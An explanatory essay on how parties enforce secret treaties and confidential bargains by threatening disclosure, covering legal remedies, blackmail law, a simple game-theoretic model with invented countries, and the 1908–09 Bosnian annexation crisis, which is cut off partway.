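# Enforcing Secret Agreements by Threatening to Disclose Them

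## Secret commitments and the limits of ordinary enforcement

A secret commitment is a promise between governments or companies whose existence or content the parties hide from others who would care about it. Governments have made such promises about alliances, military bases, nuclear weapons and intelligence. Companies make them about licences, research and settlements and sometimes, illegally, about prices. An open promise holds partly because outsiders can see it. A court can order performance, a legislature can ask questions, and future partners can notice a breach. A secret promise has little of that support, but the party that received it can warn that it will reveal the promise if the other side breaks it. Such a warning, whether stated or implied, is a disclosure threat.

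Suppose that the prime minister of Arda, an invented country, writes to the government of neighbouring Belmar and promises to close a radar station on their border within a year. Neither side publishes the letter, because the prime minister has told Arda's voters that the station will stay open. Arda is the promisor, the party that made the promise and may be tempted to break it. Belmar is the holder, the party that received the promise and could reveal it. Arda's voters are the audience, the people whose reaction would make disclosure painful for Arda. If the station is still open after a year, Belmar cannot complain to Arda's parliament without revealing the promise, but it can threaten to reveal it. Arda must then weigh what it would lose by closing the station against its exposure loss, which is whatever it would lose if the audience learned of the letter and believed it. The signed letter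 would be enough to convince the audience, while a remark made in private would be much weaker evidence.

### Forms of secret commitment

Secrecy can cover a whole agreement or only a protocol to a published treaty. The British and American signals-intelligence boards kept secret the whole of their March 1946 agreement, which laid the foundations of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership. The Anglo-Polish agreement of August 1939 openly promised help against aggression by a "European power", while a secret protocol, which Britain published only in 1945, specified that the power was Germany. In the same month, a secret protocol to the German-Soviet non-aggression treaty divided Poland and the Baltic states into spheres of influence. These examples come from Donaldson (2017), *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, a history of how secret treaties outlived attempts to abolish them.

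A private assurance between leaders may be only a letter or a remark in conversation, with no legal form. It commits the honour of the leader who gives it, but perhaps not that of his successors. Companies usually sign an ordinary contract with a confidentiality clause or, if the bargain is illegal, rely on an unwritten understanding.

Secret agreements are not rare. The American law professor Ashley Deeks estimates in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017) that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding ones a year, and probably many more that are only politically binding.

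### Why the parties want secrecy

Deeks gives five reasons why states keep commitments secret. Some commitments contain classified material, such as information from a particular intelligence system, and publishing them would defeat their purpose. Others require candour that is possible only in secret. Russia and the United States, for example, might be willing to discuss the number and nature of their nuclear weapons only on that condition. Secrecy can also spare a partner embarrassment at home, where the commitment would look like a surrender of sovereignty or an admission of weakness. Finally, governments use secrecy to avoid public opposition and to make agreements of doubtful legality.

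Japan's dealings with Theodore Roosevelt's administration over emigration show how a partner's domestic politics can influence the form of an agreement. Washington at first wanted a treaty approved by the Senate. Donaldson recounts that such a treaty would have exposed Japan's government to criticism for giving up rights under an earlier one, so the two sides left the terms in a long series of diplomatic letters.

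The reason for secrecy matters to enforcement because it determines whom the agreement is hidden from. If a government is hiding a promise from its own voters, disclosure hurts mainly that government. If both parties are hiding a military capability from an enemy, a holder who discloses it also informs its own enemy. If the agreement is illegal, it is also hidden from prosecutors, who may investigate the holder too.

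Secret alliances are the oddest case, because alliances are usually meant to deter an enemy, and an alliance cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. *The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith 2025) explains them with a formal model. An alliance pools its members' strength, but a public one can also show a rival that a state it had thought friendly is an adversary. When states are sufficiently unsure of one another's alignment, the second effect outweighs the first, and allies prefer secrecy. The model also implies that secret alliances weaken the deterrent value of public ones that exist at the same time. Bils and Smith use it to explain why secret alliances were the norm before 1914 and almost vanished in the Cold War, when the division into two blocs left little doubt about states' alignments and nuclear weapons made open alliances a stronger deterrent. Threatening to disclose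 a secret alliance is an awkward way for an ally to enforce it, because disclosure could provoke the common rival against both allies.

Deeks concludes that most of the secret American commitments that have come to light are consistent with the UN Charter, but she acknowledges that this finding does not cover those still secret. One possible explanation she offers is that governments may think it too risky to agree on unlawful acts with a partner, because the agreement might leak or the partner might change its mind. If so, fear of exposure prevents some unlawful agreements from being made.

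### How secret treaties survived

After seizing power in November 1917, the Bolsheviks published the Allies' wartime agreements from the Russian foreign ministry's files. Among them was the Sykes-Picot Agreement, by which Britain and France divided much of the Ottoman Empire. Sam Halabi, reviewing Deeks's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, observes that many people in the Middle East still treat the agreement as evidence of ulterior motives behind every Western intervention. The losses from exposing a secret agreement can apparently last longer than the governments that made it.

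Woodrow Wilson answered with the first of his Fourteen Points, a call for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations turned this into a rule by requiring members to register every new treaty with the League's Secretariat, which would publish it. No treaty was to be binding until it was registered.

Governments began to work around the rule almost at once. France and Belgium concluded a military accord in September 1920 and registered only the exchange of letters that approved it. In a handwritten comment that Donaldson found in the archives, Eric Drummond, the League's secretary-general, said that unregistered treaties were binding only "for such time as both feel bound by them". His view proved too bleak. France and Poland had a secret military accord from 1921, and each pressed the other in private to carry it out. The Poles, angry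 at delays in French military credits, insisted that France had promised the money without reservation and must pay. But France and Poland still needed each other, and Drummond's remark fits cases where one partner no longer needs the other.

In 1945, the drafters of the UN Charter kept the duty to register treaties but weakened the penalty for failing to do so. Donaldson estimates that states register very roughly half of their treaties, and suspects that disorganised ministries account for much of the shortfall. She also doubts that states will ever be able to enforce secret treaties by many of the usual rhetorical or institutional means. States that still make them may simply have faith in legal obligation.

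### What the law still offers the holder

Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, an unregistered treaty remains valid, but its parties may not invoke it before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. Donaldson notes that the article, read literally, still lets a party take the treaty to an arbitral tribunal or a domestic court. The ICJ has not enforced the bar strictly either. In several cases it referred to unregistered treaties without mentioning Article 102, though those texts had already become public in some form. In May 2017, in a case about an Indian whom Pakistan had sentenced to death, India argued that a 2008 agreement on consular access could not count because it was unregistered. The agreement was registered with the UN two days later, but according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the court eventually applied the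 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations instead.

Either party can also disclose a secret treaty by registering it with the UN, which then publishes it. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires both parties to register a treaty as soon as possible, and Article 103 ranks Charter duties above conflicting ones. Although the promisor fears this disclosure most, it would therefore struggle to show that the holder had wronged it by registering the treaty, even if the treaty contained a secrecy clause.

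Other remedies do not depend on the UN. *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* (Deeks, 2018) summarises the international lawyer Danae Azaria's argument that secrecy does not generally invalidate a state's consent to a treaty, and that an injured state can go to a tribunal outside the UN system or take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach a state's duties to the wrongdoer, but that the law permits if it is proportionate and aims to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance.

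Both remedies have a practical flaw. Litigation may reveal the secret, so the holder may suffer the harm of disclosure just to get a hearing. A countermeasure can be more discreet, since the holder need only notify the promisor, but outsiders will often see its effects. If Belmar stops honouring a public trade agreement with Arda because of the radar station, outsiders will see Belmar break a treaty and be unwilling to explain why.

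A holder who reaches a court must still prove that there was a promise. In the ICJ's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), Gabon relied on a boundary convention that, on its account, the two countries' presidents had signed at Bata in 1974. Gabon had registered the convention only in 2004 and could not produce the original. Counsel for Equatorial Guinea dismissed the evidence as "a photocopy of a photocopy", according to allAfrica's *ICJ Backs Equatorial Guinea in Gabon Islands Dispute*. The court assumed, without deciding, that the presidents had signed such a text, and asked whether the two states had meant it to bind them. It found "compelling indications" that they had not. The states had never carried out the convention's terms, and neither had invoked it when they negotiated over the same questions between 1979 and 2003. Even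 Gabon's 1999 protest, which claimed the disputed islands, did not mention it. The court concluded that the convention was not a treaty. A court may thus count a long silence against the holder, so private written reminders of the Polish kind are a sensible precaution.

Bad evidence can even help the other side. In 1924 a German newspaper printed a forged secret military treaty between France and Czechoslovakia. Donaldson calls the forgery a gift to both governments, because they could truthfully deny it. Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, then assured a parliamentary committee that he had never signed a secret treaty and never would.

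### Companies, illegal bargains and blackmail

A company that holds a lawful confidential contract is better placed than Belmar, because it can sue or, if the contract provides for it, arbitrate in private. A party to an illegal agreement does not have these options. In 1725 an English highwayman sued his partner for a share of their takings; the court dismissed the claim and fined the lawyers. Modern courts are more willing to return money paid under an illegal contract, but they will not order a member of a price-fixing cartel to keep its prices up. European Union law makes cartel agreements automatically void.

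The cheated member can still threaten to talk, but doing so risks a second offence. Blackmail ordinarily means demanding something of value under a threat to reveal damaging information. Extortion usually covers a wider range of threats, and American statutes use both words. It may be lawful to reveal the information and lawful to ask for the money, but still criminal to offer silence in return for payment. A US federal statute punishes anyone who demands or receives money or another "valuable thing" for not informing on a violation of federal law, even if the accusation is true. A cartel member may therefore report the cartel but may not sell its silence to the other members. If it reports, it may even escape punishment under a leniency programme, through which a competition authority spares a member that comes forward or reduces its penalty.

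Courts treat a threat differently when it supports a genuine claim. In England, under the Theft Act 1968, a demand with menaces is not blackmail if the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper means of reinforcing it. A real debt is not enough by itself. An American federal appeals court drew a similar line in *United States v. Jackson* (1999), in which a woman demanded $40 million from the entertainer Bill Cosby and threatened otherwise to tell a tabloid that he was her father. The court held that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if it has no connection with a plausible claim of right. As a contrast, it gave the example of a club that threatens to post the names of members who have not paid their dues. A firm is in a similar position to the club if it threatens to tell a supplier's customers that the supplier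 has not delivered what it promised, but not if it threatens to expose an unrelated scandal. A cartel member has no lawful claim to support.

No criminal court tries one foreign ministry for threatening another. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative personally. The lawyers who drafted this rule had in mind, among other things, threats to expose a private indiscretion. But the rule concerns how a treaty is made, so it does not apply to a government that threatens to publish an official promise to make the other side keep it.

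Between states, then, the obstacles to a disclosure threat are mostly practical. Publication cannot be undone, it may embarrass the holder as much as the promisor, and it does not close the radar station. Have promisors nevertheless kept secret promises, or suffered for breaking them, because the holder could publish?

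## When a disclosure threat should work: a simple model

A promisor can gain by giving the holder a way to hurt it. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let the prisoner go, knowing that he can punish him for talking. Schelling argues that companies similarly benefit from being open to lawsuits. He writes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because outsiders will hesitate to lend to a company that they cannot take to court. Belmar cannot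 safely sue Arda over the radar station, but the letter gives Belmar a hold over Arda's prime minister.

Economists call a pledge of this kind a hostage, after the people whom rulers once handed over to secure truces and peace treaties. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) uses hostages to explain how trading partners make their promises believable. It distinguishes credible commitments, which partners use to safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which a rival uses to try to gain an advantage. The best hostage is precious to the giver and of little use to the taker. A king with two daughters should therefore send the uglier one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. By this standard, Arda's letter is a good hostage if publishing it would ruin the prime minister and bring Belmar nothing. But the prime minister may doubt that Belmar would publish it for no gain.

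It is hard to find out whether criminals use secrets this way. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) repeats an old observation that active mafiosi make poor interview subjects. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna instead. Pairs of students chose whether to enter a joint venture. If either stayed out, each received €4.50. If both entered, a coin toss put one of them in charge of the proceeds. That student could share them, giving each €6.50, or cheat by taking €8.50, which cost the partner €1. After eight rounds, the researchers labelled students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the others "doves". In later rounds, some students could pay €0.50 to impose a €4 penalty on a partner they knew to be a hawk.

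Hawks who knew each other's labels cooperated more when they could impose the penalty. Those who had voluntarily revealed their labels to each other cooperated about as much as doves did. But most hawks hid their labels, and hawks revealed them less often when the penalty existed. The experiment therefore supports Schelling's logic mainly for the few people who grasped it. Punishers also lost only an eighth as much as the players they punished, whereas a government that publishes a secret letter may lose far more.

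In Schelling's story, the prisoner's shameful act is separate from his promise, and it is just as shameful whether or not he later talks to the police. In a secret commitment, the promise itself is the compromising fact, so the damage from exposure can depend on whether the promisor has kept it. The small model below takes account of this difference. It is new to this reference, and its numbers are invented. Keren Yarhi-Milo's theory of secret assurances, which bears on Nixon's promises to Beijing and Saigon, also starts from the harm that exposure would do to the promisor.

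### The promisor's choice

Six quantities matter to a promisor who is tempted to break a secret promise:

- g is what the promisor gains from a breach.
- b is the chance that the audience believes a disclosure, which depends on the proof.
- q1 is the chance of exposure after a breach.
- q0 is the chance of exposure after compliance, or the leak risk.
- Lb is the exposure loss after a breach.
- Lc is the exposure loss after compliance.

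If the promisor breaks the promise, it gains g but expects an exposure loss of b·q1·Lb. If it keeps the promise, it still expects a loss of b·q0·Lc, because the secret may come out anyway. It therefore keeps the promise if

b(q1·Lb − q0·Lc) ≥ g.

The left side is how much more the promisor expects to lose from exposure by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Suppose that Arda's prime minister would gain 10 by leaving the radar station open and that voters would believe a disclosure with a chance of 0.8. He would lose 40 from exposure whether or not he had closed the station. The chance of exposure is 0.6 if he breaks the promise and 0.1 if he keeps it. The table shows this case and three variations.

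| Case | Additional expected loss from a breach | Does he keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 × (0.6 × 40 − 0.1 × 40) = 16 | Yes |
| Leak risk q0 rises to 0.4 | 0.8 × (0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40) = 6.4 | No |
| Loss after breach Lb falls to 25 | 0.8 × (0.6 × 25 − 0.1 × 40) = 8.8 | No |
| Both changes together | 0.8 × (0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 40) = −0.8 | No |

Proof affects every case. In the starting case, the threat stops working if b falls below 0.5.

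A high leak risk weakens the threat because complying does little to protect the prime minister from exposure. Gambetta and Przepiorka make the same point about criminals, whose hold over one another depends on the police not finding out independently. Criminals would ideally face enforcers who punish severely when someone informs them but do not investigate on their own. For Belmar, the equivalent would be an Ardan press that ignores radar stations until it receives the letter.

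The second row of the table keeps q1 at 0.6, but in practice a leaky secret may also be more likely to come out after a breach, which would make the effect milder. In the starting case, Belmar must publish in about 56% of the breaches that nobody else has already exposed, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.6. If it published just as readily when the leak risk was 0.4, q1 would rise to about 0.73 and the left side would be 10.7. The prime minister would still keep his promise, but only narrowly. At a leak risk of 0.5, he would break it. Whether the threat works therefore depends on how much the holder adds to the risk of exposure.

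Lb falls in the third row because an audience that dislikes the promise may forgive its breach. Ardan voters want the station to stay open, so exposure punishes the prime minister for having made the promise. If he has broken it, the letter shows that he deceived them, but they still have their station, and he can claim that he never intended to give it up. If he has kept it, he has deceived them and closed the station as well. In the last row, where a leak is also fairly likely, the prospect of exposure gives him a slight reason to break his word.

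Belmar can avoid this problem if another audience cares more about the breach than about the promise. Arda's allies, for example, may not mind the station closing but may themselves depend on Arda's private assurances. Learning of the letter would then trouble them more if Arda had broken its promise than if it had closed the station, so Lb is greater than Lc.

Making the hostage more valuable also solves only part of the problem. In the simplest model in Raub (2009), *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the giver loses the hostage only after a breach, and the hostage works if it is worth more to the giver than the gain from the breach. The condition above reduces to nearly the same rule, Lb ≥ g, when exposure after a breach is certain, everyone believes it, and there is no leak risk. Raub then allows for bad luck. For example, an employee who has promised to repay his training costs if he leaves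 early may fall ill and forfeit the money without having cheated. Once an honest party can lose the hostage, its value also has an upper limit, because nobody will risk a very valuable hostage for a bargain that brings only a modest gain.

Arda faces a similar risk from leaks. Even if the prime minister intends to keep his promise, he expects to lose 0.8 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.2 from exposure at a leak risk of 0.1, and 12.8 at a leak risk of 0.4. He will write the letter only if the whole bargain is worth more to him than this expected loss. A more damaging letter therefore makes his promise easier to enforce, but he is less willing to write it.

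### The holder's choice

Suppose that Arda has broken its promise and Belmar must decide whether to publish. If Belmar publishes, it suffers its own exposure loss, K, perhaps because its voters would object to what it gave Arda in return. It also suffers R, the harm from Arda's retaliation, for example if Arda cancels a trade agreement or reveals secrets about Belmar. Belmar will publish only if it expects a benefit greater than K + R. Publication will not close the station, so Belmar would need to expect some other benefit.

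Backward induction, a standard method in game theory, shows what happens when there is no such benefit. It starts with the last decision and works back, assuming that each party foresees what the others will do later. Suppose that K + R is 12 and that the two governments will never deal with each other again. Belmar decides last. It would lose 12 by publishing and nothing more by staying silent, so it stays silent, whatever it said earlier. The prime minister, who decides before Belmar does, foresees that a breach will not make exposure more likely, so q1 equals q0. With equal exposure losses, the left side of his condition is then zero, and he leaves the station open, as he would have done without Belmar's warning.

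Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, obtain the same result for a threatener who demands money. He cannot extract a payment if he cannot bind himself in advance and carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. They assume that he can carry out the threat only once. This fits disclosure well, because once Belmar has published the letter, it has nothing left to threaten with.

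Schelling describes the awkward period after a threat has failed but before the threatener has carried it out. The threat has lost its purpose, and vague terms give both sides the way out they would like. If Arda promised only to "reduce surveillance of the border", Belmar can decide that a little less surveillance is enough, and Arda will have expected this. Schelling therefore advises threateners to leave themselves little discretion and to attach the threat to acts that everyone can see. A promise to close a named station by a named date meets both requirements. It also makes Belmar less likely to mistake compliance for a breach, which would raise q0.

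Belmar's threat can work even if publication is uncertain. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, observes that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out would also hurt the person making them, who therefore has to make them plausible enough. In the starting case, the prime minister keeps his promise as long as the chance of exposure after a breach is at least 0.41, so serious doubt that Belmar would stay silent would be enough.

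Such doubt may come from reputation. Suppose that Belmar expects many further dealings with Arda, and that Arda's belief in its threats is worth 2 to Belmar in each later period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit that Belmar will receive a period from now. It is lower if Belmar is impatient or if the relationship may end. If Belmar would lose its whole reputation by staying silent, then publishing saves a series of benefits worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to

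δ·2/(1−δ).

At δ = 0.9, this is 18, more than the 12 Belmar loses by publishing, so it publishes. At δ = 0.8, it is only 8, and Belmar stays silent. Belmar publishes only if δ is above about 0.86. A government that expects to lose the next election may have a lower δ than that, because its successor would get most of the benefit. The argument also assumes an open-ended relationship. If both governments knew which dealing would be their last, the threat would be empty in that one, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

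Secrecy makes it harder to build this reputation. If Belmar fails to publish a letter that nobody else knows about, only Arda learns that it backed down, whereas everyone can see a government back down from a public threat. Belmar's reputation with other governments survives, so it has less to lose by staying silent. The 2 per period must therefore come almost entirely from later dealings with Arda. Schelling notes that a party can pledge its reputation behind a threat only if there is continuity between the present issue and later ones, and for a disclosure threat those later issues must usually arise in the same relationship.

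Publication, unlike silence, is visible to everyone, so other governments will learn that Belmar reveals its partners' letters, and some will stop writing any. If their caution lowers Belmar's payoff by 1 per period, the net benefit of a reputation for disclosure falls from 2 to 1 per period. Even at δ = 0.9 that is worth only 9, so Belmar no longer publishes. Proof that Arda broke its word first would reduce the damage, but outsiders may not be able to check it, and a cautious partner may still worry about future misunderstandings.

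The holder must also judge whether the promisor would retaliate. Retaliation cannot make the letter secret again, and it usually hurts the side that retaliates, so backward induction suggests that Arda might not bother. But there are reasons to take R seriously, since a prime minister whose secret is already out has less to lose, and angry voters may now welcome a quarrel with Belmar. If each government holds a compromising document about the other, a situation called mutual exposure, Arda may have kept Belmar's secret only to protect its own, and Belmar's publication would remove that reason for restraint.

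Sometimes outsiders change what the holder would lose by disclosing. For example, a leniency programme can make disclosure profitable for a cartel member. Economists have studied that member's decision in separate formal models.

### The assurance of silence

Belmar's warning also includes a promise to stay silent if Arda closes the station. Schelling uses a two-player game to show that a threat may be useless without a matching promise. In the game, the first player would still like to harm the second after the second has given in. The second therefore has no reason to give in unless the first can commit both to punishing defiance and to not exploiting compliance.

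In the model, a doubtful assurance raises q0. If the prime minister thinks the chance that Belmar will publish anyway is about 0.3, he is in much the same position as with a leaky secret.

A threat to publish and an assurance of silence are hard to make credible at the same time. If Belmar would lose by publishing, Arda will easily believe the assurance but not the threat. If Belmar would gain by publishing, perhaps because it wants the prime minister to fall, Arda will believe the threat but doubt the assurance. Both are believable only if publishing is worthwhile for Belmar after Arda breaches the agreement but not after Arda complies.

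Reputation can create this difference. Arda's future governments will take Belmar's threats seriously if it publishes after a breach, but will see no point in keeping promises to it if it publishes after compliance. It also helps if the promisor can reverse its performance. Belmar has a reason to stay silent after the radar station closes as long as Arda could reopen it, but loses that reason once Arda demolishes the building.

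The holder may also make further demands. A king who gets his daughter back is free of the pledge. With compromising evidence, Gambetta and Przepiorka point out, it is hard to be sure that no copies exist. Belmar could return the letter, keep a photograph and ask for fishing rights the following year. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, warn that some abilities that help parties cooperate are closely related to abilities that help them coerce. Belmar could use Arda's letter to enforce the original promise or to try to extract a new one.

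Victims who expect further demands can have reason to refuse the first one. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that paying an extortionist $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages further threats. Shavell and Spier consider a threatener who would benefit from carrying out his threat and who can repeat his demand over a fixed number of periods. They find, by backward induction, that the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. The threatener would do the harm even after the last possible payment, so the victim would refuse to make that payment. Both sides know this, so earlier payments cannot buy lasting safety either.

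A prime minister in this position may prefer to leave the station open and accept the consequences, or to publish the letter himself with an explanation that suits him. Belmar can reassure him by limiting its demand to the terms of the letter and giving him something compromising in return. A signed reply admitting what Belmar offered for the closure would be enough. However, the reply also increases K + R, which makes Belmar's silence more believable but its threat less believable. The exchange may also be hard to start, since neither side wants to hand over such a document first.

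### Partial, deposited and automatic disclosure

Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as ways a party can bind itself. Belmar cannot openly enforce a contract about a secret letter, but it can disclose part of the secret, or hand the decision to publish to someone else or to a machine. Each step also affects the risk of a leak. With exposure losses of 40 and b at 0.8, the prime minister keeps his promise if q1 exceeds q0 by at least 0.31. A step that raises q1 and q0 equally does not strengthen the threat, and it makes compliance more dangerous for him.

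Partial disclosure means showing the letter to one person whose opinion matters to the prime minister, such as the leader of a smaller party in his coalition. It resembles a tactic Schelling recommends, which is to break a large threat into a series of smaller ones. In his example, a donor's threat to end all foreign aid may not be believable because carrying it out would hurt both sides too much. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the first few cuts teach the recipient to expect the rest. Showing the letter to one politician likewise harms Belmar less than publishing it would, and it demonstrates that the letter exists and that Belmar is willing to use it.

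The leak risk, however, rises at once and stays higher even if Arda complies, because the politician will still know what he read. Suppose partial disclosure raises q1 from 0.6 to 0.8 and q0 from 0.1 to 0.3. The left side of the prime minister's condition remains 16, but his expected loss from compliance triples from 3.2 to 9.6. Belmar would do better to choose someone who would also suffer from publication, such as a coalition partner who fears losing office and so has a reason to press the prime minister in private. An opposition leader has a reason to call the newspapers instead.

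Belmar could deposit the letter with a law firm or a neutral government, with instructions to publish it if the station is still open on a certain date. The third party does not share Belmar's exposure loss, and it may lose future clients if it ignores its instructions. If Belmar cannot cancel those instructions, Arda has less reason to hope for a last-minute change of heart. The third party might also make the assurance of silence more believable by destroying the letter after the station closes, though Belmar would still have to convince Arda that it had kept no copy.

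The more people handle a deposited letter, the greater the risk that it leaks, and the risk lasts as long as they keep it. *How to organize crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) studies a similar trade-off in criminal organisations, where sharing information widely can strengthen trust among members but leaves the organisation more vulnerable to the police. If only a few people handle the letter and they keep it secure, the deposit may add little risk. But the third party also needs to know what Arda promised and to judge whether it complied. If Arda has switched off the radar without dismantling it, the two governments may disagree about whether it kept its promise. If it did and the third party publishes the letter anyway, Arda is harmed despite having complied.

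Rules for settling such disagreements can create new ways to apply pressure. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, examine two published schemes that hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In one scheme but not the other, a seller who can bind himself in advance with a self-executing program can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that actually arrived, and so to lose a deposit. Because schemes with the same purpose can differ in this way, Arda would need to check the exact terms of a deposit before trusting it.

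Automatic release removes the last decision. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a game in which one player can hand over a coin or keep it, and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. The first player keeps the coin unless the second player can commit himself to automatic retaliation, because without that commitment the threat is not credible. A computer that was certain to publish Arda's letter after a breach would have the same effect as the commitment. K and R would still be painful for Belmar, but Belmar could no longer avoid them by staying silent.

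Of the three methods, this one can raise both q1 and the leak risk the most. If the computer publishes on a set date unless someone stops it, a software fault, a lost password or an official's illness could expose the letter after Arda had complied. Requiring a human order before publication would reduce that danger, but it would bring back the decision Belmar wanted to remove. The computer also cannot detect whether a radar station is open. Someone has to enter that information, and if Belmar does so, Arda must trust Belmar's honesty as much as before.

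The promisor has to know about the device in time, and may respond with one of its own. Landis and Schwartzbach discuss the British prime minister's letters of last resort, which contain orders for submarine commanders in case a nuclear strike destroys the government. In their variation, an enemy who can read the letters orders its own submarines to strike if a letter calls for retaliation. This gives the prime minister a reason not to write such a letter, and whoever commits first has the advantage. Arda could similarly arrange to release Belmar's secrets as soon as it detected an automatic threat.

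Automatic release also prevents the two sides from calling off the disclosure after a threat has failed, even if both want to. If bad weather delays the dismantling of the station by a week, Arda and Belmar may agree that the delay does not matter but be unable to stop the computer from publishing the letter.

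## Austria-Hungary's threat to publish Russia's secret consent, 1908 to 1909

In the months after October 1908, Russia publicly opposed Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Austria-Hungary threatened to publish papers showing that Russia had privately agreed to it. By the end of March 1909, Russia had accepted the annexation and received nothing in return. The disclosure threat may have helped bring this about, but Germany also threatened Russia that March, and Russia was not ready for a war. The two ministers who had made the bargain also disagreed about its terms.

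### What Vienna had in its files

The Treaty of Berlin of 1878 let Austria-Hungary occupy and administer Bosnia and Herzegovina, which still belonged in name to the Ottoman Empire, but left their final ownership unsettled. Austria-Hungary and Russia had been discussing that question in secret since July 1876, when their emperors met at Reichstadt in Bohemia and reached an oral understanding, which the two sides recorded somewhat differently. In the Budapest Convention of January 1877, Russia accepted Austro-Hungarian control of the provinces in return for Austria-Hungary's benevolent neutrality in Russia's coming war against the Ottomans. In an 1881 treaty among the three emperors, Russia and Germany endorsed Austria-Hungary's right to annex the provinces.

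Under Tsar Nicholas II, Russia became more guarded about annexation. His foreign minister, Count Muraviev, replied in 1897 that it would raise "an extensive question requiring special scrutiny". Even so, the Russian diplomat Nekljudov (1920), in *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917*, counted four times that Russia had contemplated annexation in confidential talks with Austria-Hungary. Two of them, Emperor Franz Joseph's visit to St Petersburg in 1897 and a later meeting at Mürzsteg, fell in Nicholas's reign. He could also have counted the treaty of 1881.

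The most dangerous paper was among the newest, a letter of 2 July 1908 from Alexander Izvolsky, by then Russia's foreign minister, to his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, Alois Lexa von Aehrenthal. Izvolsky proposed discussing an exchange in which Austria-Hungary would annex Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Russia would gain passage for its warships through the Turkish Straits, between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The ban on such passage had kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the war against Japan in 1904 and 1905. Publishing the letter would reveal that Izvolsky had raised the annexation three months before he began to denounce it.

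### The bargain at Buchlau

Relations between the two governments were still good enough for a deal. In April 1908 Izvolsky had told the Duma, Russia's parliament, that he did not oppose an entente with Austria-Hungary (Kodet, *The Young Turk Revolution and Austria-Hungary*). Both ministers also had personal reasons to want a deal. According to Nekljudov, Aehrenthal hoped to present the provinces to Franz Joseph in the sixtieth year of his reign, while Izvolsky hoped a success in the Near East would make Russians forget their defeat by Japan.

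Aehrenthal and Izvolsky met on 16 September 1908 at Buchlau, a castle in Moravia. According to Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, they chose so remote a place because other governments could not watch them there, and because they disliked each other and wanted to keep the meeting short. They talked alone for six hours, and nobody took minutes. Izvolsky agreed to write up the conclusions. Aehrenthal asked for the text on 21 September, and Izvolsky replied two days later that he had sent it to the Tsar for approval. The text has never been found. Aehrenthal's account survives only as an undated office copy.

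Izvolsky gave his version on 4 October, in a report for the British ambassador in Paris. After Aehrenthal's death in 1912, The Spectator, a London weekly, relayed a further claim in Russia's favour, that Austria-Hungary had agreed to wait until Russia had enough notice to win its friends' consent. The table compares these claims with Aehrenthal's.

| Point in dispute | Aehrenthal's version | The Russian version |
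|---|---|---|
| Consent | Russia would keep a "friendly and benevolent attitude" to the annexation | Russia would not fight over the annexation, but the signatories of the Treaty of Berlin had to settle it |
| Timing | Probably the beginning of October | Only after sufficient notice |
| The Straits | Austria-Hungary would be equally benevolent if Russia sought passage for single warships | Russia would insist on opening the Straits as part of the settlement |
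| Serbia | No land | Some land |

On 30 September Aehrenthal told Izvolsky, who was in Paris, that the annexation would take place a week later. The Austro-Hungarian ambassador there passed on the news before the agreed date. Rauchensteiner blames the scandal that followed on this indiscretion and on the Tsar's hesitation over the bargain. Vienna announced the annexation on 6 October. Britain then refused to let Russian warships through the Straits, so Izvolsky got nothing in return for consenting to the annexation.

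Izvolsky now claimed that he had gone to Buchlau only to arrange a possible congress of the great powers, at which Austria-Hungary could have presented its case with Russian support. Aehrenthal considered this a shameless excuse and regarded Russia's failure over the Straits as Russia's problem. But Izvolsky had said much the same on 4 October, before the announcement, so he did not invent the claim after the public outcry. Aehrenthal had promised very little. In a written proposal before the meeting, he had said only that Austria-Hungary would not automatically join the other powers in backing Ottoman resistance over the Straits.

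### The threat and its audience

Serbia, which hoped one day to unite with Bosnia, mobilised its army and demanded that Austria-Hungary either reverse the annexation or give Serbia land in compensation. In *Defense of National Interest and Sovereignty*, a thesis on Serbian policy in the crisis, Manojlovic (1997) observes that Britain, France, Italy and Russia objected to Austria-Hungary changing the Treaty of Berlin without their consent, but did not dispute its right to acquire the provinces. Izvolsky demanded an international conference, and Russia supported Serbia's claim to compensation. Pan-Slavs in Russia, who believed their country should lead and protect the other Slavic peoples, protested loudly against the annexation.

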